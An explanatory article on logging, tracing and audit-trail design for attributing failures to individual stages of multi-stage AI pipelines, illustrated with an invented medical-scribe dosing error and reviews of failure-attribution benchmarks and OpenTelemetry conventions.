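# Logging and audit trails for finding which component of a multi-stage AI pipeline failed

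## What it means to attribute a failure to one stage

Many AI products are pipelines, in which the output of one step becomes the input to the next. A tool that answers questions about a company's documents may first search for relevant passages, then pass them to a language model that writes an answer, then pass the answer to a second model that checks it. Each step is a stage, with its own input, output and job. An intermediate output is the output passed from one stage to the next, which the user normally never sees. A component is either a stage or a part that several stages share, such as a database, a tool or the language model itself.

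Failure attribution means identifying the component, and where possible the exact step, that caused a wrong final result, so that people know which part to repair. It depends on records the system made while running.

The simplest such record is a log, a series of time-stamped entries that a program writes as it works. A busy system's log mixes entries from thousands of requests. A trace links the records of one request. The *Observability primer* in the documentation for OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, defines a trace as the path of a single request through multiple services. A span records one operation within that request. In the examples on OpenTelemetry's *Traces* page, each span has a start time, an end time and an identifier that ties it to its trace.

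The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes an audit log as a "chronological record of system activities". A full audit trail must also be protected against unnoticed change and show which component versions were live and who approved them. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage language-model pipeline, "audit" instead refers to a stage of the pipeline, in which a model notes whether the evidence has degraded. The study warns that this is not an independent institutional audit.

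### Why the final output is not enough

In a four-stage pipeline, each stage might be right 97% of the time when its input is right. If the stages' errors are independent and no later stage corrects an earlier one, all four are right in about 88.5% of requests (0.97⁴), so the pipeline fails in about 11.5%. With ten such stages, it would fail in about 26%.

The 88.5% depends on both assumptions. It rises if a later stage catches mistakes. It also rises if errors cluster in the same difficult requests, such as noisy recordings, because several stages then fail on one request instead of failing on different ones.

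Under the same assumptions, the first error is in stage 1 in about 26% of the failed requests and in stage 4 in about 24%, with stages 2 and 3 in between. So someone who knows only that the result is wrong can do little better than pick a stage at random.

### An invented case: the wrong dose

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note or chart entries. In this fictional case, a patient tells her doctor that she used to take 20 mg of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and now takes 10 mg. The scribe has four stages.

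| Stage | Job | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribe the visit | The recording | A correct transcript, with the old dose and the current one |
| 2 | Write an instruction for the medication list | The transcript | "lisinopril, currently 20 mg" |
| 3 | Fill in the dose field | The instruction only | 20 mg |
| 4 | Make the draft entry | The dose field, and a chart that says 10 mg | 20 mg, with no warning |

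The doctor sees only the last cell, where the same "20 mg" would have appeared if stage 1 had misheard the patient or if stage 3 had filled in the wrong number from a correct instruction.

AI scribes in real use make mistakes with drugs. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a cardiology clinic, describes medication capture as "inconsistent" and reports that the software turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried such a system in a simulation listed incorrect doses among their safety concerns. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 current users reported errors in 10–30% of the documentation, though about half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

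Plant care in a medication list is easy to notice, but a 20 mg dose of lisinopril is ordinary enough to be overlooked if it is incorrect. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* raises the more general concern that AI errors may be less noticeable than a clinician's own, and so more likely to pass undetected into whatever system uses the note next.

### Which stage failed?

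The most natural way to attribute a failure to one stage is to pick the earliest stage whose output is wrong although its input was adequate. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) makes the same distinction in reliability modeling. It separates a "primary error", which arises in a stage regardless of what earlier stages did, from a "propagated error", which bad input triggers. If a car's camera delivers a sharp image and the detection software still misses the object in it, the software has made a primary error.

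Stage 2 of the scribe is in the same position as that software, because it had a correct transcript and picked the old dose. Stage 3 then copied the wrong number accurately, so its error was propagated and stage 2 was the first stage to go wrong.

An investigator can apply this definition by comparing each stage's output with its input, without working out what would have happened if a stage had behaved differently. However, the definition can select a stage whose error was harmless. If stage 1 had also misspelled the name of the patient's pharmacy, it would be the first wrong stage, but correcting the misspelling would leave the dose at 20 mg.

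*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead ties responsibility to the outcome. It covers multi-agent systems, in which several language models take turns to act and each action counts as a step. (A pipeline with a fixed order of stages is a simple case.) A mistaken action in a failed run is a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed. The test keeps everything before the replaced action the same and lets what follows change accordingly. If several mistakes pass, the earliest is the decisive step.

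If stage 2 is corrected in this way, it writes 10 mg, stage 3 fills in 10 mg, and stage 4 enters a dose that agrees with the chart, so the run succeeds. Correcting only stage 4 would probably also save the run, because it would warn of the mismatch and the doctor could settle the question from memory of the visit. Correcting the misspelled pharmacy would not save the run. Stages 2 and 4 both pass the test, so the failure is attributed to stage 2, the earlier one.

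The harmless slip in the pharmacy's name is ruled out as the decisive error if the later stages simply run again on the corrected input. But Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this repairs the later stages too, so correcting the pharmacy's name would also correct the dose, and the slip would count as decisive. Later papers that adopt the definition are clearer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the run unfold from the corrected step, and *ReCast* (2026) has the system re-execute from there. *ReCast* also states that the steps it does not name may still contain errors, so stage 4 may need work even when the official answer is stage 2.

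The labels in a dataset may not follow the formal definition. For their benchmark, Who&When, Zhang and colleagues had three experts read 184 failure logs and judge which agent was at fault, without re-running anything. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were instructed to choose the one with the "most serious" mistake. An expert who thinks ignoring a contradicting chart is worse than mixing up two doses could follow that guideline and name stage 4. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark paper, reports that expert annotators disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. Any accuracy score, including the 14.2% of steps that Zhang and colleagues' best method got right, measures agreement with such labels.

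*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would often place the failure at a later step. In its benchmark, TraceElephant, if a later component has the explicit job of catching an early mistake, the decisive step is the one where that component fails to catch it. In the paper's example, an agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later, so the verifier is responsible. Under this rule, the scribe's failure belongs to stage 4 if comparing the new dose with the chart was part of its job, and to stage 2 if stage 4 was only supposed to enter what it received.

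The appendix to the same paper gives a formula that differs slightly from the rule in words. The formula picks the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. It ignores what each stage was assigned to do, and its result depends heavily on what counts as feasible. If stage 4 is a plain script with no code for comparing doses, it cannot save the run, and the formula picks stage 2. If stage 4 is a language model that would point out the mismatch unprompted in one run out of fifty, a successful continuation exists right up to the end, and the formula picks stage 4 even though nobody assigned it that check. The rule in words seems the better guide for a working pipeline, provided that somebody has written down what each stage is supposed to check.

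Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. By that definition, the scribe's failure again belongs to stage 2, because no later stage corrected the dose. Their definition differs from the Who&When labels when a system makes an error, recovers and then fails for another reason. In one Who&When log, the label places the failure at step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not access the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues point out that the system recovered by switching to an agent that reads files. They place the critical failure later, when the second agent tried to open a file at a path it had made up. A developer who trusted the original label would have tried to improve the web browsing.

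All of these definitions assume that some step spoiled the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked this for agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. They searched each failed run for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal, and the "decisive step" is by convention the point where it stopped. Omissions are easier to locate in a fixed pipeline. If stage 2 had left lisinopril out altogether, the omission would still show up in one particular intermediate output. Failures that require two components to go wrong together are harder to attribute, and there may be no good way to choose a single step.

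### Causing, revealing and answering for a failure

Much confusion about attribution comes from failing to distinguish the part that caused a failure from the part that revealed it and the person accountable for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planner that selects an obsolete software interface, a coding agent that builds on it faithfully, and a verifier that reports that the result does not work. The error message comes from the verifier, which worked correctly. The planner is the first part to suspect, but only if it had access to the current interface. If the index it searched returned stale documentation, the fault may lie in the index.

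In the lisinopril case, no stage revealed the error. It might be discovered when a pharmacist queries the prescription or the patient feels dizzy, but neither event would identify stage 2 as the source.

An error may pass through several stages between the one that introduces it and the one that reveals it, and some of those stages could have caught it. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, separates these cases by what was visible at the time. An agent that keeps using a wrong product number has missed a correction if the mismatch was visible and a lookup could have resolved it. If the number looked valid, the agent only inherited the error. Stage 3 inherited its error, since it never received the transcript or the chart. Stage 4 did receive the chart's 10 mg figure. It could not tell from the chart alone which dose was right, because charts go out of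 date and a patient may know better, but the disagreement was enough to justify a warning.

A component can have the information needed to catch an error without being responsible for catching it. Jarmak holds a component responsible for missing an error only if checking for it was that component's assigned job. Jarmak wants the contracts in force during the run to settle what was assigned, because in hindsight almost any later stage could have caught the error.

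Someone can also be accountable for an error they didn't cause. According to the cardiology report, the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". A doctor who signs the draft is accountable for the 20 mg dose, and the company may be accountable in a different way for letting stage 4 write to a medication list without making it compare doses. But the wrong dose still came from stage 2. If an engineer records "clinician failed to review" as the cause, stage 2 will go unfixed and keep mixing up old and current doses.

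## Dividing the pipeline so that errors can be located

An investigator could attribute the wrong lisinopril dose to stage 2 because the invented scribe saved a transcript, an instruction and a dose field. If a single model call had turned the recording straight into a chart entry, the log would contain only the recording and "20 mg", with no intermediate output to compare. More logging would not have helped, because the system would never have produced that output. The errors a log can locate depend on earlier design decisions about where one stage ends and the next begins, what each stage must deliver, what data it can access and what it may do.

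A division between stages is useful if a person can judge a stage's output from its input alone. For example, a person can check a transcript by reading it while listening to the recording. Splitting a single judgment between stages prevents this kind of check. If one model call started to work out whether a drug was still current and another call finished, nobody could mark the first call's unfinished answer right or wrong.

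### A contract for each stage

In programming, a "contract" is a statement of what a piece of software requires and what it guarantees in return. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) applies the idea to single calls to a language model. Some constraints govern when the program may make the call and with which inputs, some shape the request, and some determine which replies the program accepts. The paper also grades how strongly the program enforces each constraint. "Give the current dose, not an earlier one" is "prompt-only" if it appears only in the written instructions to the model. A rule that every dose needs a number and a unit can be "code-checked". The strongest grade, "capability-bound", would apply to a rule against deleting chart entries if the scribe had no means of deleting them.

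The paper distinguishes the contract a call needs from the contract the code enforces, and the difference matters when attributing a failure. If the contract for stage 4 of the scribe required a comparison of doses and nobody built it, the repair is to add the comparison.

Code can check the form of an output far more easily than its truth. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned the logs of industrial work shifts into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. A single prompt contained the whole log and requested the whole summary in JSON, a text format that software can read. All the outputs were valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which required certain sections to be present and filled. The model had silently dropped content, so the next crew might have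 seen no events recorded for a shift that had many.

The engineers then checked whether each value in the summary already existed in the input. More than half did, including timestamps and operator-assigned severity levels. In the new pipeline, ordinary code copies those fields. The model answers narrow questions about each log entry, such as which section it belongs in, and tags every answer with the entry's identifier. Code then merges the answers with the copied fields. If the model also outputs a value for a copied field, the code keeps the source's value and logs a violation. In the last step, which Microsoft calls the least validated, the model links conclusions to source entries. Engineers can now trace a wrong timestamp to the code or the original log, and a wrong classification to the model's answer about a specific entry.

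The share of summaries that met the contract rose from 0% to 47%, then to 73% and 100%. The engineers found the remaining gaps by comparing failed summaries with their inputs. In every failing case, the operator had logged no system conditions, and the pipeline left sections empty. The pipeline now fills these sections with an entry stating what it examined and that it found nothing. This lets a reader distinguish a quiet shift from a bug, but part of the improvement came from simply adding these entries. The test used only 15 synthetic logs, and a summary could still pass with an event in the wrong section.

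*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared, on a larger scale, how often models follow a required format and how often the values they give are correct. It gave 21 models a source text and a schema, which specifies the fields of an answer and their types. The models nearly always followed the schema, but the best score for exactly correct values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong if the answer key has "American", and correct values count as wrong if they are in the wrong order. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and the authors' company has a model in the comparison. Newer models may well do better, but a medical scribe also extracts values from conversation, and a format check won't catch a wrong dose written in the right format.

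Forcing a model to follow a schema can make its output worse. Providers offer modes that block any output that breaks the schema. In *ExtractBench* (2026), these modes sometimes lowered accuracy, and on complex schemas they could also lower the share of valid outputs. A model with an ordinary prompt can leave a difficult field blank and still get the others right, and the blank is more useful to an investigator than an invented value.

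### The design of Hyperscribe

Hyperscribe is an ambient scribe from Canvas Medical, a US company that makes electronic health record software. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in Hyperscribe, arranged like those of the invented scribe.

| Stage | Output | Information available |
|---|---|---|
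| 1. Audio to transcript | Timestamped utterances with speaker labels | The audio and the end of the previous transcript segment |
| 2. Transcript to instructions | Separate clinical intents, each with an identifier and a command type | The labeled transcript |
| 3. Instructions to parameters | Completed fields, with standard codes for drugs and diagnoses | The instruction and minimal patient demographics |
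| 4. Parameters to commands | Structured actions for the chart | The parameters and the full patient chart |

The designers kept the chart history out of stage 3 so that the model would not fill in fields from old records instead of the conversation. This also helps an investigator locate errors. If a new entry contains a diagnosis that nobody mentioned in the visit, the diagnosis more likely came from a stage with access to the chart than from stage 3.

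The stages are less separate in practice. Patient context already limits which commands stage 2 can choose. Hyperscribe also processes a visit in short segments, and each round can revise entries from earlier rounds. Commands from one round provide context for later ones, so information from the chart could reach an early stage through them. An investigator has to find both the stage and the round in which a value went wrong.

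Hyperscribe can change the chart only through a closed list of commands. Canvas Medical's *Which commands does Hyperscribe support?* listed 34 in November 2025, including Diagnose, LabOrder and StopMedication. Because every instruction has a known type, engineers can count failures by type. The model can still choose a permitted but wrong command, for example by recording a drug as a current medication when the doctor has stopped it.

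### From complaints to a prompt

Between September and December 2025, clinicians using Hyperscribe left 107 free-text comments. Shah and colleagues sorted them into five themes, and some comments fall under more than one.

| Theme | Comments | Share | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to generate commands properly, such as one-sentence treatment plans | 42 | 39.3% | New method of detecting instructions, restructured schemas, custom prompts |
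| Praise | 26 | 24.3% | None needed |
| Control of the recording session | 22 | 20.6% | Redesigned buttons and status display |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 16.8% | Custom prompts, explanations to users |
| Speaker misattribution | 8 | 7.5% | New prompt, new speech-to-text provider |

In one of the eight misattribution comments, a clinician wrote that Hyperscribe "misattributed her discussion of her dad's psychiatric issues as her issues". The team traced the failure to stage 2, whose prompt gave only vague instructions about recognizing speakers. Engineers rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and switched to a speech-to-text provider with better speaker recognition. Misattribution comments then dropped to two.

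Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their cycle of feedback and repair works. But the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The comments came from early adopters, and a change in who commented could have shifted the percentages even if the software stayed the same.

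Some complaints also did not come from a faulty stage. One clinician could not stop a recording while it was paused, which is a problem with the buttons. The team answered several complaints about detail with "customer education", its category for software that works as designed but not as the user expected. The cause of one case of data contamination between patients remained unclear.

### Does the design make failures attributable?

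Shah and colleagues claim that Hyperscribe's logs show whether a failure began in detecting an instruction, filling in its fields or building the command. The design makes this plausible, but nobody measured how often the team's attributions were right. Some authors built the system, and Canvas Medical funded the study. Planting known faults, or having outside investigators attribute the same failures independently, would have been a stronger test. Experts who label agent logs often disagree about which step was responsible, so the team's own attributions are not enough to support the claim.

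Either of two changes could have reduced the misattribution complaints. In their discussion, Shah and colleagues write that the team modified only the stage 2 prompt, but they also report the new speech-to-text provider, which belongs to stage 1. When a patient talks about her father, stage 2 can confuse whose illness it is even if the transcript correctly labels her as the speaker. But clinicians who reviewed Hyperscribe's notes also saw doctors' personal anecdotes recorded as patient history, which a wrong speaker label could cause. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that such labeling errors can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding. Checking the speaker labels in the eight original transcripts would help show whether the errors came from stage 1 or stage 2.

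The team also compared seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, most of them segments of real visits. Each version wrote ten notes per case. A language model scored the notes against rubrics, weighted lists of requirements that clinicians had written for each case. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) explain in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* that a rubric counted as valid only if the clinician's preferred note consistently outscored the worst one over three scoring runs.

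The first version had a median score of 84.0%. The next three changed the prompts, the schemas and the detection of instructions, and their medians stayed between 83.3% and 83.9%. The fifth used newer foundation models, the general-purpose language models the scribe runs on, and the median rose to 94.7%. It stayed near there in the last two versions. The authors credit the models more than the prompts or schemas. Better models might also explain some of the fall in complaints, since the new schemas and detection method barely changed the median. The scores measure the finished notes, so they cannot show whether anyone traced an error to the right stage.

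*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) gives a clearer example of a local repair. In its system, one component lists the details missing from a request and another asks the user for them. With LLaMA 3, the second component asked for details that weren't on the list, so the fault was in the question-writing prompt rather than the list. Changing only that prompt brought the success rate to 100% in one setting and 95% in another.

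But the faulty stage is not always the best one to change. In the experiments in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026), patching the stage diagnosed as the bottleneck was the worst option, and patching earlier stages worked better. The paper attributes this to later stages adapting to the usual errors of earlier ones. This undermines Shah and colleagues' suggestion that a team can fix one prompt without re-validating the other stages. They are more cautious in their own release procedure, where they run each changed version against all 823 cases.

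### The price of finer stages

Splitting a stage narrows the search for an error, but it also adds a handover where information can be lost. If the original stage is right 97% of the time, each half must be right about 98.5% of the time, including errors caused by the handover, to maintain that accuracy (0.985² ≈ 0.97).

Dividing a pipeline into more model calls takes more time and money. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had a planner, an executor and a critic answer multiple-choice questions in turn. Because each stage gave an answer and the correct answer was known, a simple rule could find the stage where an error began. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three roles, the pipeline got 93.5% of exam-style questions right, compared with 92.4% for a single call to the same model. On programming questions, both scored 99.2%. Overall,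 traceable pipelines cost about two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

Some weak evidence suggests that dividing a pipeline improves its results. *AeroSpectra Sentinel* (Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) split an asthma assessment into five prompts, and detection of danger signs rose from 72.5% to 85.0%. However, all 40 cases were synthetic, and the answers counted as correct came from the prototype's own rules.

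The largest losses in accuracy may come from information that a stage fails to pass on. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a four-stage pipeline on math problems. Each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output in the first version, and also received the original problem in the second. Gemma-3-12B, the model with the largest difference, solved 15.0% of the problems in the first version, 55.5% in the second, and 79.5% with a single call per problem instead of the pipeline.

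The wording of one stage's instruction can cause much of the accuracy lost at handovers. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues told a stage to list the numerical quantities in a problem and the question asked. When they told it to also keep "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. Without the relationships, the list could be accurate but useless to the next stage. An investigator looking for the first wrong stage might clear the one that made the list, because it had followed its instruction.

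Isolation also makes errors harder to repair, as Bu, Peng and colleagues found in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026). They planted a wrong value in the first of four stages. With isolated stages, the pipeline kept 23% to 67% of its fault-free accuracy, depending on the model. When the later stages could also see the original problem, it kept 69% to 96%. A checking stage that saw the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points over one that did not. Without the problem, the checker changed no answers on two of the four models and damaged fault-free runs on the other two.

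Both papers tested fairly small open models, mainly on math, and the losses may be smaller with other models or tasks. They recommend showing the original input again to the stage just after the handover that loses information. In the lisinopril case, stage 3 would receive the transcript along with the instruction, so it could detect that the patient now takes 10 mg. Copying the old dose would then count as a stage 3 failure, and an investigator would need a record of exactly what that stage had received.

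## What to record at each stage

A stage's record should let someone compare what the stage received with what it produced, even months later. A stage built around a language model has at least three parts that can fail: the code that assembles the input, the model, and the code that turns the model's reply into a value for the next stage. If the log holds only that final value, an investigator may be able to identify the stage that failed but not which part of it to repair.

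| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Trace, span and parent identifiers | Which request does this belong to, and which operation started it? |
| Stage name, start and end times, tokens used | Which job was this, and what did it cost? |
| Complete input | What exactly did the model receive? |
| Raw output | What did the model reply? |
| Parsed output | What did the next stage get? |
| Model and prompt versions | Which model and which wording were live? |
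| Sampling settings | How much could the reply vary by chance? |
| Retrieved documents | What evidence did the search return? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the stage ask of other software, and what came back? |
| Errors and finish reason | Did the operation break off or run out of space? |
| Retries | What did earlier attempts produce, and why did the program reject them? |
| Later human edits | What did a person change afterward? |

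The complete input includes the instructions, the data and anything the code added. If the code feeding stage 2 of the scribe had cut the transcript off after the patient mentioned her old dose, the transcript in stage 1's record would still be correct, and only stage 2's input would show that the current dose never reached the model.

The log needs two entries for the model, the name the program requested and the version that answered, because a program may request a general name such as "latest" and leave the provider to choose the version. The prompt version is useful even if the log already holds the full text, because after the diagnosis the team can use it to find every other visit that used the same wording.

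Sampling settings such as temperature control how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. Recording them shows whether an error could have been due to chance, though an exact replay also requires the random state. For retrieved documents, an identifier is enough only if nobody edits the document later. Otherwise, the log should include the document's version or text.

An error field records whether an operation finished, not whether its result was right. In OpenTelemetry, a span's status is "Unset" by default, meaning the operation completed without an error. Stage 2 would have had this status when it wrote 20 mg. The finish reason can be more informative, since a reply that stopped at its length limit may be missing its last few drugs.

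Each retry needs its own record. According to Shah and colleagues, Hyperscribe repeats a model call up to three times if the connection fails, and up to three times if the reply is malformed or breaks the schema. Suppose stage 2 first gave the right dose in a plain sentence, a format check rejected it, and the second reply was well formed but wrong. A log of only the accepted replies would not show that the pipeline had rejected the right answer.

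The log should keep both the draft and the doctor's edited version. An edit may be the first sign that something went wrong, and it supplies a corrected value to compare with the draft. But doctors also reword correct notes and change doses after the visit, so an edit doesn't prove that the draft was wrong.

### The record for stage 2

In the lisinopril case, a full record of stage 2 might look like this. All the values are invented.

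| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | visit-7c41 |
| Span and parent | s2, started by s0 (the whole visit) |
| Stage | 2, medication instruction |
| Time | 10:42:07 to 10:42:09 |
| Model | Requested "scribe-latest", answered by "scribe-2026-10" |
| Prompt | medication-instruction, version 12 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.2, at most 300 output tokens |
| Complete input | "List each medication. Give the current dose, not an earlier one." Then the whole transcript, including "I used to take 20 milligrams of lisinopril, and now I take 10." |
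| Retrieved documents and tool calls | None |
| Raw output | drug: lisinopril; status: current; dose: 20 mg |
| Parsed output | "lisinopril, currently 20 mg" |
| Finish reason and errors | Normal stop, no error |
| Attempts | 1 |
| Later human edits | None |

The input contains both doses and a request for the current one, so the transcript arrived intact and the code filled in the prompt correctly. The parsed output matches the raw output, so the parsing code didn't cause the error. The error therefore came from the model, given this prompt and these settings. The record can't show whether clearer wording would have prevented the mistake, or whether the same call would have returned 10 mg on a second try.

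### How identifiers link the records

Besides the trace identifier, each span has its own identifier and, unless it is the first, its parent's identifier. In an example from OpenTelemetry, the span "hello" has no parent, which marks it as the root, and the spans "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations" both have the identifier of "hello" as their parent identifier. Software can use these identifiers to assemble the tree even when the spans come from different machines.

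A parent identifier shows which operation contains another, but not which outputs a stage used. All four stages of the scribe could be children of one span for the visit, with no identifier connecting stage 3 to stage 2. The connection is easy to guess when there is one drug and the stages run in a fixed order, but guessing becomes unreliable if stage 2 writes six instructions or a later round revises two of them.

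The log should give every intermediate output an identifier and repeat it in the record of each stage that uses the output. Hyperscribe's instructions already have identifiers, so an investigator could follow one drug through the later stages. OpenTelemetry offers span links, which connect a span to other spans outside the parent-child tree. For example, a link can join two traces when the first request queues a job that runs much later.

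### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Companies can record the same facts under different names, which makes it hard for one tool to read another's logs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI provide common names, but they are still changing. Their old page on the project's website now has only a notice, *Moved*, that directs readers to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI infrastructure, dates the move to June 2026. As of August 21, the new repository had no official release, and the conventions still had the status "Development".

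OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes how VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, exports traces, metrics and events for every agent interaction. A typical trace has one span for the agent's whole task, with a child span for each model call and tool call.

OpenTelemetry's default settings are poorly suited to failure attribution. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from before the move, requires a span for a model call to name the operation and the provider. It recommends recording the temperature, the model that produced the response, the finish reason and the token counts. The instructions, the messages to and from the model, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all "opt-in". With default settings, a scribe would record which model stage 2 called and that the call took two seconds, but not the transcript or "20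 mg".

OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and replies by default because they are often large and may contain private information. A team that wants them can put the text on the spans, which the project considers suitable for testing environments, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. For production systems with sensitive data or a large volume of logs, the project recommends separate storage, because the team can then restrict access to the text without restricting access to the timings. Redaction and protection against tampering require further measures.

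Field names can also differ between stages because the conventions have changed. The provider field used to be "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name". The project told makers of older logging libraries to keep using the old names by default, so two libraries in the same pipeline may record the same fact under different names. A search for the new name would then miss some stages without warning. It helps to record which version of the conventions each stage follows.

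Some useful fields have no standard name. In late November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list on the project's main site had fields for a prompt's name and an agent's version, but none for a prompt's version, a parsed output or a later human edit. The new repository may add them, but until it does, teams have to define their own.

### How much the inputs help

The best available test of these fields comes from TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues whose definition of the decisive step often points to a later stage. They ran three systems 380 times in total, and 220 runs failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, had 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, had 91. Both worked on questions that require research and tool use. The other 44 failures came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

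The researchers placed a program between each system and its language model to copy every request and reply, so they didn't have to alter the agents. They also saved tool results where these were visible, and metadata including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems labeled the failures. They first worked independently, naming the responsible component and the decisive step and marking the cases they were unsure of. All three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Finally, each reviewed some of the others' labels, and the group reopened any that looked inconsistent.

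In the first round, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the paper describes the failed runs as evenly distributed among the three annotators, and measuring agreement requires at least two people to label the same run. The final labels are unanimous, but discussion can lead annotators to agree on a wrong label.

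Chen and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, attribute the failures using records with different parts missing. In one method, the model used tools to list all the outputs or open the input and output of a chosen step. In the other, it received the record in a single prompt. In both, the model was also given the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

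| Record available | Navigating the log: component | Navigating the log: step | One prompt: component | One prompt: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The log-navigating method found the right step in 17% of cases when it had just the outputs and in only 30% when it had everything available, a difference of about 29 failures out of 220. The paper's headline figure of a 76% improvement is the relative gain from 17% to 30%.

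Removing the inputs from the logs made it harder to find the failed step than removing the metadata did. The two losses overlap, probably because the input to a step usually repeats the task and other context in the metadata. Finding the failed component depended less on inputs or metadata. An investigator can often guess from the outputs that the web-browsing agent was at fault, but needs to know what the agent had seen to identify the step where it failed.

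The comparison is somewhat biased toward full records because the people who wrote the labels had read them. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current models may extract more from any log. But if a log omits a step's input, even a much better model can only infer it.

Being able to re-run the system improved accuracy less than the inputs did. When the method could restart a run at a suspected step with a changed input, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which is about seven more failures traced to the correct step. Component accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

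Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, the older benchmark, whose logs contain the agents' outputs but not their full inputs. They judged that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of its 184 failures from those outputs. In one such case, they re-ran the original system to recover the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. Saving inputs during the original run is more reliable, because a system with random sampling may behave differently the second time.

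### Levels of detail and sampling

Saving all of this for every request produces a lot of text, most of which nobody will read. Shah and colleagues describe three levels of logging in Hyperscribe. A summary of each processing round gives its duration and token counts. A more detailed log for each stage holds the requests and responses. The most detailed level keeps the history of prompts and replies for each instruction.

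An investigator can start with the summary and open the other levels as needed. The summary can't replace those levels because it would reveal a round that took five times as long as usual, but not the wrong lisinopril dose, since 20 mg takes as many tokens as 10 mg. Hyperscribe records prompts and responses only while audit logging is on, so enabling it after a complaint won't recover them for the visit in question.

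Sampling also saves space, by keeping the traces of only some requests. In head sampling, the system decides near the start of each request whether to keep its trace, for example by choosing a random 5% of requests. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that 1% or less can represent the rest of a busy system's traffic very accurately. That is enough to estimate how long stage 2 usually takes. But if a pharmacist asks about one patient's prescription, a 5% sample has a 1 in 20 chance of containing that visit.

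In "tail sampling", the system waits until it has most or all of a request's spans before deciding whether to keep the trace. It can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long, which works for failures that the software detects. The lisinopril run was quick and ended without an error, so these rules would discard it, and the pharmacist's question might arrive weeks later.

OpenTelemetry advises teams to consider sampling if they produce 1,000 or more traces per second, and to consider avoiding it if they produce only tens of small traces per second or if regulation prohibits dropping data. With one trace per visit, a scribe that handled 100,000 visits in a ten-hour day would average fewer than three traces per second. Its traces would be large, but storing the text separately seems better than discarding some of the traces.

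Storing the text of requests separately from their spans can preserve it when the sampler drops those spans. In OpenTelemetry's design, the code that uploads the text should run whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The stored text then needs its own copy of the trace identifier, because there may be no span pointing to it.

### Common recording faults

A common mistake is to log the prompt template, a fixed text with blanks for data such as the transcript, instead of the filled prompt. Stage 2's record then contains the same words for every patient, and nobody can tell whether the current dose was in the input.

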